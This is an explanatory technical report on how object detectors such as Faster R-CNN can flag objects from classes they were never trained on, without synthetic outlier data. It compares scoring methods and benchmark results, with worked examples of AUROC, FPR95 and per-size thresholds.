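# Detecting unknown objects in object detectors without synthetic outlier data

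## What a detector does with an object it was never taught

An object detector, today almost always a neural network, finds objects in an image and names each one. It returns a list of detections, each with a box, a class name and a confidence between 0 and 1. The class names come from a fixed list. A detector for driving scenes might have ten, such as car, pedestrian and traffic light, and it learns them from photographs on which people have drawn and labelled boxes.

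Roads contain more kinds of object than the ten on a detector's list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection deals with inputs unlike the training data, which for object detectors are mostly objects whose class is not on the list. Objects of the listed classes, in the kind of picture the detector learned from, are in-distribution (ID). *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the field's standard benchmark, gives the example of a moose. A network trained on cars and other street objects can draw a box round the animal and label it, with high confidence, as one of the classes it knows.

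### One image through Faster R-CNN

Most experiments on this problem use Faster R-CNN, which Ren, He and colleagues introduced in *Faster R-CNN* (2015). *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still calls it a leading choice where accuracy matters, and lists driving, medical imaging and video surveillance among its uses.

Suppose a detector receives a road photograph of 1000 by 600 pixels with a car and a moose in it. The counts that follow are for the 2015 version; later versions differ in detail. The detector's backbone, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the photograph into a feature map, a coarse grid with one cell for every 16 pixels in each direction, or about 60 by 40 cells. Each cell holds a few hundred numbers that describe the patch of image around it.

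The region proposal network then picks out regions for the detector to examine further. At every cell it considers nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, or about 20,000 for the whole picture. For each anchor it computes a correction to the box's position and size, and an objectness score. Ren and colleagues define objectness narrowly, as membership of a set of object classes rather than background, and the training labels come from the boxes people drew. The fit between two boxes is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. An anchor is a positive example if its IoU with some labelled box exceeds 0.7, or if it is the best match for that box. It is a negative example if its IoU is below 0.3 for every labelled box, so an animal that nobody labelled supplies negative examples.

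The proposals overlap heavily, so the network applies non-maximum suppression. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold (0.7 at this stage), and repeats with the remaining boxes. It also clips boxes to the image boundary. At test time, it passes the 300 best proposals to the next stage.

The second stage, which comes from *Fast R-CNN* (2015), classifies the proposals. It cuts out the part of the feature map under each box and pools it to a small grid of fixed size, so that a truck filling half the frame and a pedestrian far down the road yield equally many numbers. Further layers turn this grid into one feature vector per box. The last layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights to get the logits, one raw score per class plus one for background, and a layer beside it refines the box coordinates. The softmax function then converts the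 logits f into probabilities:

p(class c) = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

Suppose the box around the moose gets invented logits of 3.6 for pedestrian, 1.2 for car, 1.0 for rider and 0.5 for background, with logits low enough to ignore for the other seven classes. The exponentials are 36.6, 3.3, 2.7 and 1.6, which add up to about 44, so pedestrian gets a probability of 83%. That probability depends only on the gaps between the logits, so it measures how far pedestrian outscores the other options, not how much the animal resembles a pedestrian. Background is the only option that could stand for "something else", and its meaning depends on what lay outside the labelled boxes in training.

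The detector then discards every box whose confidence falls below a threshold. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), this threshold is usually set where the detector scores best on its trained classes. Another round of non-maximum suppression removes duplicates, leaving a handful of detections out of hundreds of candidates. If the architecture allows it, an engineer can still look up the feature vector and the full set of logits for each remaining detection. YOLOv8, a popular single-stage detector, supplies logits for each box but no feature vector for each detected object, so Montoya and colleagues could run only the logit-based methods on it.

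### What can become of the moose

A detector that was never trained on moose may label one "pedestrian" with 83% confidence, with no later step to correct the error. An added check may catch that detection and mark it as unknown. The detector may also miss the moose and draw no box around it.

Most OOD detection methods for object detectors are added checks of this kind. The check computes a number from the logits or features of one detection, and a threshold on that number separates ID from OOD. Montoya and colleagues call the check a monitoring function for the base detector, and they warn against confusing its threshold with the detector's own confidence threshold. The confidence threshold determines which boxes the detector outputs, and the OOD threshold then determines which of those keep their class name.

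The check needs a box to work on, so it cannot help with a moose that has none. The box can be lost at several points. The region proposal network may give the animal a low objectness score, the second stage may score background highest, the best class may fall short of the confidence threshold, or a stronger box nearby may suppress it. Such misses are common. On OpenImages test photographs chosen to contain no trained class, Montoya and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes produced no detections in 59% of the images, and one trained on everyday photographs produced none in 27%.

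It is less clear which of those points removes most of the boxes. In preliminary experiments for *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection*, Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues (2022) found that the region proposal network detected unlabelled background objects with high confidence, even though the way anchors get their training labels suggests that this network would lose most of them. If that finding holds widely, many unknown objects get a proposal and lose it in the second stage. Montoya and colleagues also write that the confidence threshold is "perhaps" the main bottleneck. Lowering it would give the OOD check more candidates, but it would also let through more low-confidence boxes on everything else.

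By the standards of ordinary detection, drawing no box around an unknown object is correct, because training rewards the network for ignoring anything outside its list of classes. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the output is used. Fontanel and colleagues describe a car whose detector was trained on city classes and which meets a wild animal on a country road. If the detector classifies the animal as background, the car has no obstacle to brake for, and checking the remaining boxes can't recover the missed animal.

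### New classes, bad weather and whole images

If the training pictures all show sunny afternoons, a car at night or in heavy rain is also unlike the training data, but "car" is still the right label. The literature calls this change in how familiar things look covariate shift, and calls the arrival of new classes semantic shift. Du and colleagues use a semantic definition, in which a detected object is OOD when it belongs to none of the labeled classes. Under that definition, a score that rises with darkness will raise false alarms about ordinary cars at night. A warning that the detector is working in the dark might still be useful, but it needs a different test with different correct answers.

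The two kinds of shift get mixed up in practice. When Du and colleagues studied how their method's settings affected its results, they added speckle noise to the ordinary validation photographs and used them as a stand-in for OOD data, according to a footnote. The noisy photographs contain the same 20 classes as the clean ones, so a setting that separates noisy dogs from clean dogs may not separate dogs from foxes well.

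Whether an object is "new" also depends on the detector's list of classes. A horse is unknown to a detector trained on the standard benchmark's ten driving classes but familiar to one trained on its general photographs, while the reverse is true of a traffic light. The list also leaves out any classes the network learned before it was trained for detection. Ren and colleagues start from a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and describe this as standard practice. ImageNet's categories include the zebra, so a network can have learned features from thousands of zebras before anyone tests it on the zebra as an "unknown".

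Many methods in the wider OOD literature give one verdict per image, which suits a classifier because it assigns one label per image. Du and colleagues point out that such a verdict is ambiguous for a detector, because one image can contain both familiar and unfamiliar objects. Flagging the whole road photograph would cover the car as well as the moose and locate neither. A verdict per box is more useful but harder to get. It also cannot flag an object that the detector drew no box around, whereas an image-level score is available even when the detector draws no boxes.

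### What "without synthetic outlier data" rules out

One way to make a network respond differently to unknown objects is to train it on examples of them. Outlier exposure, in its original form, uses real photographs from another collection to represent the unknown. Such photographs are hard to gather and to clean of known classes, so other methods synthesize the examples as images, image regions or, in the case of VOS, feature vectors. Detection without synthetic outlier data uses no such synthesized examples, and this report also excludes training on real ones.

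Without synthetic outliers, an engineer may still use the labelled training images as often as desired, fit a statistical model to the feature vectors of known objects, set the alarm threshold on held-out ID images, and compare the predictions of several versions of the same network. Some of these methods leave the trained detector's weights unchanged. Others retrain the detector or vary its weights, which is allowed as long as they use nothing as a stand-in for unknown objects.

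UNKAD, the method of Fontanel and colleagues, is a borderline case of training without outlier data. It uses no outside or synthetic data. It searches the training photographs for regions that have high objectness but an IoU of no more than 0.3 with any labelled box, labels them "unknown", and trains the classifier with "unknown" as an extra class. Because these regions stand in for unknown objects, a strict reader would count the method as outlier exposure, with the outliers taken from the training set.

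Outlier data can also be used to choose a method's settings. ODIN, a scoring method from image classification, has two adjustable parameters (a temperature that flattens the softmax, and the size of a small change to the input image). Fontanel and colleagues note that its original procedure learns both on a validation set of OOD images. A method that trains only on known objects may therefore still get part of its result from unknown ones, so it helps to check how the settings were chosen when comparing published numbers.

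### Computing AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Nearly every paper reports three measures. One of them, mean average precision (mAP), covers only the trained classes. Evaluators rank all the detections for a class by confidence and, at each step down the list, calculate precision (the share of detections so far that match a labelled object) and recall (the share of labelled objects found so far). The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for that class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Papers report mAP to show that a method has not damaged the detector. If the detector is frozen, its mAP cannot change. In their comparison, Du and colleagues report the same mAP, 48.7%, for five different scores computed on the same trained network.

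The other two measures evaluate the OOD score. Here are ten invented detections from a detector with the 20 classes of the general-photograph task, sorted by a score that is higher for less familiar detections.

| Score | Image set | Detector's label | What the box contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | ID | dog | dog |
| 1.5 | ID | car | car |
| 2.1 | ID | person | person |
| 2.6 | OOD | horse | zebra |
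| 3.0 | ID | bus | bus |
| 4.4 | OOD | dog | fox |
| 5.2 | ID | bottle | lamp |
| 6.0 | OOD | car | bare wall |
| 7.3 | OOD | TV | laptop |
| 8.9 | OOD | chair | elephant |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen ID detection scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD detection. Five of each give 25 pairs, and a pair is correct when the ID detection has the lower score. The OOD detection at 2.6 has three ID detections below it, the one at 4.4 has four, and the other three have all five. This gives 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 22 correct pairs out of 25, so the AUROC is 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

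FPR95 starts from a threshold that accepts 95% of ID detections and asks what share of OOD detections it accepts along with them. With only five ID detections, 95% means all five, so the threshold has to sit at 5.2. The zebra and the fox pass under it. Two out of five makes an FPR95 of 40%, and lower is better. (The name, "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", can confuse, because the "positive" class is the familiar one. A false positive here is an unknown object let through, where an engineer might have expected a false alarm.)

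AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts. If the score of the bottle detection rises from 5.2 to 7.5 and nothing else changes, AUROC falls from 88% to 80%, while FPR95 doubles from 40% to 80%. The threshold has to rise to accept the bottle, and it then accepts the wall and the laptop too. FPR95 depends almost entirely on the known objects that look least familiar, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still be poor at flagging unknown objects. In the same comparison, the plain softmax confidence of the detector trained on general photographs reached an AUROC of 83% against unknowns from MS-COCO, but at the 95% threshold it let through 71% of the OOD detections.

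### The 2022 benchmark and its counting rule

Du and colleagues set up two test tasks. The detector in the first learns from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with people, six animals, seven kinds of vehicle and six household items. The detector in the second learns from BDD100K, a set of driving scenes labelled with pedestrians, riders, cars, trucks, buses, trains, motorcycles, bicycles, traffic lights and traffic signs. The unknown objects for both tasks come from MS-COCO and OpenImages, two large general photograph collections. The team selected images whose labels included none of the trained classes, then checked them by hand for any remaining objects from those classes.

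| | PASCAL VOC task | BDD100K task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained classes | 20 | 10 |
| Training images | 16,551 | 69,853 |
| ID test images | 4,952 | 10,000 |
| OOD images from MS-COCO | 930 | 1,880 |
| OOD images from OpenImages | 1,761 | 1,761 |
| mAP of the ordinary Faster R-CNN | 48.7% | 31.2% |

In the BDD100K task, the ID images are road scenes and the OOD images are general photographs, so more than the object classes differs between them. A score could do well on this task partly by responding to the type of picture.

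The test runs the trained detector on the ID test images and the OOD images, computes the OOD score for every detection that passes the confidence threshold, and calculates AUROC and FPR95 from those scores. Each detection takes the label of its image, ID or OOD. As Montoya and colleagues explain, a box on an OOD image therefore counts as OOD whether or not it covers a labelled unknown object.

The rule is practical because it needs no labelled boxes for the unknown objects. Annotators of large collections leave many things unlabelled, and a detection on one of those would be hard to judge with a rule that relied on labels. The OOD images must contain no trained class, but Montoya and colleagues later found trained classes in some of them, mostly people and dining tables.

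The invented table follows the same rule, so each detection counts as ID or OOD according to the image it comes from. The "car" on a bare wall is an ordinary false detection with no unknown object under it, yet rejecting it as OOD counts as correct. The lamp that the detector labels "bottle" belongs to an untrained class, but it is in an ID image, so it counts as ID and the threshold has to accept it. Without that row, the threshold would drop to 3.0, the zebra would be the only OOD detection accepted, and FPR95 would fall from 40% to 20%. An OOD image on which the detector draws no box adds no row, so it changes neither AUROC nor FPR95.

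## Scoring each detection from known objects alone

The benchmark can test any method that gives each detection a single score. Most of the methods below leave the detector unchanged and compute this score from each box's logits, its feature vector (available in Faster R-CNN), or both. SIREN, Generalized ODIN and CSI retrain the detector, still on known objects only.

### The procedure for a frozen detector

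Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, collect their statistics in a way that suits most of these scores. They run the detector on its own training images, under the same detection rule as in later use, and keep every detection with its box and predicted class. An engineer following them would also store the logits and feature vector, and use these detections to fit any quantities a score needs, such as the average feature vector of each class. The engineer then computes the score for detections on ID images that the detector did not train on, and sets the threshold so that 95% of the scores fall below it. On a new photograph, the engineer runs the detector as usual, scores each box the same way, and replaces the class name with "unknown" for any box above the threshold.

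This way of collecting statistics needs no labels, so a bare wall that the detector mistakes for a car is included in the average for cars. In VOS, Du and colleagues avoid such mistakes by averaging over the labelled objects of each class. However, the detector's own boxes resemble the ones it will draw later, including those that fit loosely or cover half an object. The threshold should be set on images outside the training set, because the network has fitted its weights to the training images and may respond to them more strongly than to new photographs of the same classes.

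The moose from the first section shows why a score needs a reference. Its top logit of 3.6 makes the detection suspicious if real pedestrians usually get 9, but not if half of them get less than 3.6.

Some of the scores below originally measured familiarity. Their signs are flipped here so that a higher value always means a less familiar detection.

### Softmax, ODIN and energy

The simplest score is the detector's own confidence with a minus sign, usually called maximum softmax probability:

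s = −max_c p(class c)

The reasoning is that an object halfway between the known classes should split the probability among them, but many unknown objects aren't halfway between any classes. Lee and colleagues, for example, show a giraffe that Faster R-CNN labels "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. Detection also has a problem that image classification doesn't, because the detector has already used confidence to decide which boxes to output. On PASCAL VOC the confidence threshold is 0.5728, so the least confident unknowns are removed before the score can be used to flag them.

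ODIN divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

s = −max_c exp(f_c/T) / Σ_k exp(f_k/T)

In their comparison Du and colleagues keep the original setting, T = 1000. At that temperature every exponential is close to 1, and for K classes the top probability is approximately

1/K + (f_max − f_mean) / (K·T)

ODIN in effect ranks detections by the gap between the top logit and the average logit. This helps where the plain softmax saturates. For example, logits of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) give nearly identical top probabilities of 0.9999 and 1.0000, but their gaps are 6.7 and 13.3.

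ODIN's other half is a small change to the input image. Computing that change requires derivatives of the class probability with respect to the pixels, but in Faster R-CNN the step that crops regions out of the feature map interrupts them. Du and colleagues therefore set the size of the change to zero, so the ODIN results for this detector measure only the effect of the temperature.

The energy score uses the sum that the softmax divides by:

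E = −log Σ_c exp(f_c)

The energy formula can also include a temperature T, as in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). The usual choice, T = 1, leaves nothing to tune, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists among the method's attractions. The original paper, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), illustrates energy's advantage over softmax confidence with two images given to a classifier, one familiar and one from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Their softmax confidences are almost the same, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

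### When a difference in energy signals an unknown

Take two invented detections from a detector with three classes.

| Logits | Top probability | Top logit minus average | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 3 | −5.02 |
| (2, −2, −3) | 0.976 | 3 | −2.02 |

The second set of logits is the first with 3 subtracted from each. The softmax depends only on the gaps, so it gives both detections the same probability, and so does ODIN at any temperature. The energy rises by exactly 3. The general relation is

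E = log p_max − f_max

where p_max is the top probability and f_max the top logit. For the first detection that is −0.02 − 5. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* puts the relation the other way round: the logarithm of the softmax confidence is what remains of the energy score after shifting all the logits by their maximum.

A detection above the VOC threshold has a p_max of at least 0.5728, so the logarithm of its p_max is at least −0.56. Its energy is therefore within 0.56 of the negative of its top logit. This means that, among the boxes a detector outputs, energy measures little more than the size of the top logit.

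The top logit is roughly the length of the feature vector times the length of the winning class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. An unfamiliar object may contain few of the patterns the network learned to recognize, which leaves the feature vector short and the logits low. In that case, the difference between energies of −5.02 and −2.02 is informative. If 95% of held-out known objects have an energy below −3, the second detection is above the threshold and is labeled "unknown". If the 95% point is at −1.5, the detector produces similarly weak logits for many known objects, and both detections are accepted as known.

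The classification loss depends on the softmax probabilities, so subtracting 3 from every logit leaves it unchanged, and training does not directly fix the level of the logits. Any link between low logits and unfamiliar objects is a by-product of how the network builds its features, and other things can lower the logits too. For example, a known object such as a car may produce a short feature vector when it is blurred, distant or half-hidden. *MARVEL* (2026) notes that when some classes have far more training examples than others, feature length often correlates with class frequency, so objects of a rare known class can look unfamiliar just because the class is rare. Conversely, an unknown object that shares its shape and texture with a known class, such as a zebra for a detector trained on horses, can have a long feature vector and high logits.

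Energy also has a probabilistic justification, but it relies on an assumption that classification training doesn't guarantee. Du and colleagues compare the probability of a class given the image, p(x, y)/p(x), with the softmax, exp(f_y)/Σ_k exp(f_k). If the numerators correspond, so do the denominators, and the sum of exponentials is proportional to p(x), the density of the training data, so low density would mean high energy. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) points out that the actual density also requires a normalising constant, but that constant is the same for every input and doesn't affect the ranking. The bigger problem is that equal ratios don't imply equal numerators. Both rows of the table have the same class probabilities, so classification training doesn't favour either, even though the sum of exponentials is 20 times as large in the first row as in the second.

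### Distances to the known objects

The other family of scores compares the feature vector of a new detection with those of known objects. The Mahalanobis distance starts from the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The covariance describes how much the features vary around their class means in every direction:

s = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

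Here z is the feature vector of the new detection. The minimum selects the nearest class, so the score does not depend on the class that the detector predicted.

Suppose the feature vector had only two numbers, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5 within every class. A box 4 units from the mean along the first direction would score (4/4)² = 1, while a box 2 units away along the second would score (2/0.5)² = 16, because a deviation counts for more where known objects vary less. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class, this score ranks boxes by their density under the nearest class.

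Real features may not form such clouds. In *SIREN*, Du, Gozum and colleagues (2022) plotted the features of Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector without region proposals, and found them too irregular for the Gaussian assumption. They also report that calculating the covariance takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable. Faster R-CNN's last feature vector has 1,024 numbers, so the covariance matrix Σ has about 525,000 distinct entries to estimate. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a quarter of the VOC training images yielded 13,453 detections, which suggests over 50,000 for the whole set. Inverting Σ then magnifies estimation errors most in the directions where the features vary least.

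Nearest-neighbour scoring makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It scales every feature vector to length 1, stores the training vectors, and measures the distance from a new vector to the k-th closest stored one:

s = ‖z − z_(k)‖

Using the distance to the tenth nearest neighbour, for example, instead of the first keeps a single odd training detection from making a new object look familiar. When feature vectors are scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two of them equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so only direction affects the nearest-neighbour score. The energy score depends heavily on the feature vector's original length, so the two scores can fail on different objects.

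This method requires storing vectors and searching through them for each new box, whereas the energy score requires storing only a threshold. Fifty thousand vectors of 1,024 numbers take up about 200 megabytes in single precision.

### ViM and Gram matrices

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines a feature score with the logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and splits each new feature vector into a part that lies along those directions and a leftover part r. Known objects should leave little over. ViM multiplies the length of r by a factor α, set so that on the training data the average of α‖r‖ equals the average top logit. It then treats the result as the logit of one additional class, whose probability is the score:

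s = exp(α‖r‖) / (exp(α‖r‖) + Σ_c exp(f_c))

The log-odds of this probability equal α‖r‖ + E, which ranks detections in the same order as the probability itself. ViM is therefore the energy score E plus a penalty, α‖r‖, for features that point in directions that are rare among training features.

The Gram-matrix method looks at combinations of features. A convolutional layer has many channels, each with a value at every position. The Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of channels, the sum over positions of the product of their values:

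G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) · F_j(p)

For each predicted class, the method records the smallest and largest value of each entry on the training data. To score a new detection, it measures how far each entry falls outside the range for the predicted class, divides that distance by the size of the limit passed, and adds up the results. It repeats this with the features raised to higher powers and sums over layers. A dog's fur and a car's headlight may each be ordinary, but a detection with both should give feature products outside the usual range for either class.

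Du and colleagues apply Gram matrices to the detector's classification branch. If that branch has already reduced a box to a single vector, only one position is left, and each entry of the matrix is the product of two features. By then, much of the information about which patterns occur together across the object is lost.

### Retraining on the known classes

Everything so far takes the features as they are. An engineer who can afford to train again might instead arrange them so that a simple distance works. SIREN does this with labelled known objects and nothing else. It adds a small network beside the detector's ordinary output layers that maps the feature vector of each object to a shorter vector r of length 1, a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Each class c has a prototype μ_c, also of length 1, and a concentration κ_c. The model for a class is a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which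 plays the role on a sphere that a round Gaussian plays in ordinary space:

p_c(r) = Z_d(κ_c) · exp(κ_c μ_c·r)

Z_d(κ) = κ^(d/2−1) / ((2π)^(d/2) · I_(d/2−1)(κ))

I is the modified Bessel function of the first kind, and Z_d makes the density integrate to 1. The dot product μ_c·r is the cosine of the angle between the object and the prototype. When κ is 0, the density is the same everywhere on the sphere. When κ is 10, the density at the prototype is exp(5), or about 148, times the density 60 degrees away.

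For M training objects with labels y_i, the loss is

L = −(1/M) Σ_i log [ p_(y_i)(r_i) / Σ_c p_c(r_i) ]

The loss falls when an object moves towards the prototype of its own class relative to the others, so each class forms a compact cluster. Du, Gozum and colleagues add this loss, with a weight β, to the detector's usual losses for classification and box position. Recomputing every prototype from the whole training set would be slow, so they update a class's prototype with each new object of that class. In most of their experiments, they keep 95% of the old vector, add 5% of the new one and rescale the result to length 1. The concentrations are trainable, so a varied class can form a looser cluster. With Deformable DETR trained on VOC and tested on COCO unknowns, learned concentrations gave an AUROC of 78.2%, against 77.7% for the best fixed value.

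At test time there is a choice of score. The first uses the fitted distributions and measures the density under the best-fitting class:

s = −max_c p_c(r)

The second score is the nearest-neighbour distance from before, computed on r. In the SIREN paper's Faster R-CNN experiments with COCO unknowns, it reached an AUROC of 89.7%, compared with 85.4% for the density score, even though the density score matches the training loss exactly. The density score uses one prototype and one concentration to describe each class as a round patch on the sphere, but classes may well have other shapes.

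SIREN's loss still compares only known classes. It trains the detector to place dogs and buses in their own patches, but it doesn't constrain where an unknown object such as a fox goes. The method works to the extent that unknown objects land in the gaps between patches, and because training includes no unknowns, only a test can show how often they do.

Generalized ODIN changes the classifier. It writes each logit as a quotient, f_c = h_c / g, where h_c measures how well the object matches class c and g is a learned number shared by all classes. g is meant to capture how familiar the input is, so that h_c gives a cleaner score at test time, but no labels supervise this separation. For the detector version, Du and colleagues replaced the classification head with the variant that uses cosine similarity for h_c, and trained it.

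CSI uses contrastive learning, which pulls two altered copies of the same object together in feature space and pushes different objects apart. It also treats copies rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as different objects and trains the network to predict the rotation. This is meant to produce richer features than classification alone would require. Strictly speaking, a rotated copy, such as an upside-down bus, could be considered a substitute for an unfamiliar object, much like UNKAD's background regions, although CSI never labels it "unknown".

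### What retraining costs

SIREN adds almost no training time. Du, Gozum and colleagues report that Faster R-CNN takes 2.1 hours to train on VOC with or without SIREN, and 4.9 hours with CSI. The appendix to *SIREN* lists 9.7 hours for plain Deformable DETR, 10.1 with SIREN and 17.1 with CSI, on eight graphics cards.

Accuracy on the known classes can drop. Generalized ODIN and CSI both lower Faster R-CNN's mAP on VOC from 48.7% to 48.1%, according to Du and colleagues. SIREN at its chosen settings does not lower Deformable DETR's mAP, which is 60.8% with SIREN and 60.6% without it. But raising the loss weight β from 1.5 to 2.5 lowers mAP to 56.0%, so the result depends on tuning. SIREN's appendix describes testing the settings on VOC photographs with speckle noise, a questionable stand-in for unknown objects that VOS also used.

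Besides taking training time, retraining a detector already in use changes its boxes and its mistakes on the known classes, so the engineer has to repeat whatever testing the old detector went through. Scoring detections from a frozen detector changes only which boxes keep their class labels.

### Results on PASCAL VOC

Until recently, comparisons of these scores came from several papers whose runs differed slightly. Lee and colleagues recomputed most of the scores on one public Faster R-CNN and one shared set of detections, with 17,155 from ID images, 1,216 from the COCO images and 2,171 from the OpenImages ones. All results are percentages.

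| Method | Uses | AUROC, COCO | FPR95, COCO | AUROC, OpenImages | FPR95, OpenImages | Origin of the figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | logits | 83.2 | 72.0 | 81.4 | 74.6 | re-run |
| ODIN | logits | 83.3 | 57.7 | 82.6 | 59.5 | re-run |
| Energy | logits | 83.6 | 57.4 | 82.6 | 59.7 | re-run |
| Nearest neighbours | features | 84.7 | 60.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 | re-run |
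| ViM | both | 74.6 | 92.0 | 72.2 | 92.5 | re-run |
| Mahalanobis | features | 58.0 | 96.9 | 55.4 | 97.6 | re-run |
| Gram matrices | features | 79.9 | 62.8 | 77.6 | 67.4 | copied from VOS |
| Generalized ODIN | retrained | 83.1 | 59.6 | 79.2 | 70.3 | copied from VOS |
| CSI | retrained | 81.8 | 59.9 | 83.0 | 57.4 | copied from VOS |
| SIREN | retrained | 88.4 | 51.7 | 87.2 | 53.1 | own checkpoint and detections |

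AUROC barely distinguishes softmax, ODIN and energy. With COCO unknowns, their scores are within 0.4 points of each other, and each has a sampling error of around half a point because there are only 1,216 OOD detections. FPR95 does separate them. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID detections, softmax flags 340 of the 1,216 COCO detections and energy flags 518. Energy improves the ranking near that threshold, but this improvement is mostly hidden in AUROC, which averages over all pairs of ID and OOD detections.

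Besides those 518 correct alarms, the threshold produces about 858 false ones, because it is set to reject 5% of ID detections. Some of the 858 may be real unknown objects, like the lamp in the first section's invented table. In ordinary use, unknown objects would presumably make up a smaller share of all detections, so an even larger share of alarms would be false.

Nearest neighbours leads energy by 1.2 points of AUROC with COCO unknowns and trails it by 0.7 with OpenImages. Its figures also vary more between papers. Du, Gozum and colleagues measured 87.1% with COCO unknowns, 2.4 points above the re-run, while the two papers' softmax and energy results agree to within 0.3. The method leaves more choices open, including k, the layer, and which training boxes to store, and the difference between the two runs is twice its lead over energy. For a frozen Faster R-CNN, energy seems the sensible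 method to try first, because it needs no stored features or settings and nearest neighbours gains little over it on this benchmark.

The Mahalanobis distance does worse than chance at this threshold, letting through 97% of unknowns where a random score would let through 95%. ViM adds a feature penalty to energy, which lowers AUROC by 9 points compared with energy alone. When Lee and colleagues moved the boxes slightly, to an average IoU of 0.64 with their original positions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis and ViM fell by 8 to 12 points on VOC, compared with less than 3 for nearest neighbours and less than 2 for softmax and energy. A plausible explanation is that Mahalanobis and ViM magnify directions in which known features hardly vary, and small placement errors show up in those directions.

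The formula can work better in other settings. The re-run computes the distance on the detector's last feature vector, and using a different layer and comparing boxes of similar size changes the result completely, as the next section explains. The distance also does much better on driving scenes. In image classification, too, the better score depends on the dataset. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025), a dissertation by the lead author of VOS and SIREN, reports that for a classifier trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the average AUROC is 72% for Mahalanobis and 89% for energy. On the small images of CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis is ahead, by 81% to 77%.

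Among the retrained detectors, only SIREN clearly beats the frozen scores. The figures for Generalized ODIN and CSI are copied from the VOS table, so they are best compared with the other results there. Neither method exceeded the energy score in that table, which reached 83.7% with COCO unknowns and 83.0% with OpenImages. SIREN's 88.4% comes from its own detections, so some of its lead over the frozen scores could reflect different boxes. In a cleaner comparison within the SIREN paper, the nearest-neighbour distance gets 87.1% on the plain Faster R-CNN and 89.7% after SIREN training, a gain of 2.5 points from retraining. With OpenImages unknowns, the gain is 4.3 points.

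The case for retraining is much stronger for Deformable DETR. It computes a separate yes-or-no probability for each class instead of a softmax over all classes, so softmax confidence, ODIN and energy don't carry over directly. Distance scores also work poorly on the unmodified detector's features. With COCO unknowns, the nearest-neighbour distance reached only 62.2% on the unmodified detector, and SIREN raised it to 78.2%.

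## Setting the alarm level for boxes of different sizes

The usual threshold accepts 95% of known detections across all box sizes combined. This fixes how many known objects set off false alarms, but not which ones. If known objects in small boxes get scores that mark them as less familiar, most false alarms fall on small boxes, and large unknown objects are accepted as known.

### One threshold for two sizes

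Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy example. Known and unknown objects are each split evenly between small and large boxes. The score is a distance from the known objects, normally distributed with a variance of 1. Known objects have a mean distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones. The means for unknown objects are 2 higher, at 12 and 2.

Among small boxes alone, the distance of a random unknown object minus that of a random known object is normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The AUROC for large boxes alone is also 0.92.

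When all boxes go into one pool, half of the pairs mix sizes.

| Known box | Unknown box | Mean difference | Chance that the unknown is farther out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| small | small | 2 | 0.92 |
| large | large | 2 | 0.92 |
| large | small | 12 | 1.00 |
| small | large | −8 | 0.00 |

The four kinds of pair are equally common, so the pooled AUROC is the average of the last column, 71%. The score separates known from unknown objects equally well at both sizes, but it never rates a large unknown object as more unusual than a small known one.

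A single threshold that accepts 95% of known boxes is 11.28. It rejects 10% of the small known boxes and almost none of the large ones. It flags 76% of the small unknowns and none of the large ones, so FPR95 is 62%. If each size has its own threshold, set 1.645 above the mean for known boxes of that size, the test rejects 5% of known boxes and flags 64% of unknowns at both sizes. FPR95 drops to 36%. The test flags fewer small unknowns than before because the threshold for small boxes is now higher, which halves their false alarms.

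Separate thresholds don't always improve detection. If every unknown object in the toy case were small, the pooled AUROC would be (0.92 + 1.00)/2 = 96%, and separate thresholds would lower it to 92%. Small size would then be evidence that an object is unknown, and comparing small boxes only with other small boxes ignores that evidence.

### How uneven the false alarms are in practice

Image classifiers have the same problem with classes. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the highest logit has a different distribution for each class, so one threshold rejects far more images of some classes than of others. The overall false-alarm rate therefore changes with the mix of classes. Similarly, in the toy case, if a camera saw 90% small boxes instead of 50%, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 9%. Guarrera and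 colleagues set a separate threshold for each predicted class, which keeps the false-alarm rate for each class near the chosen level regardless of the mix.

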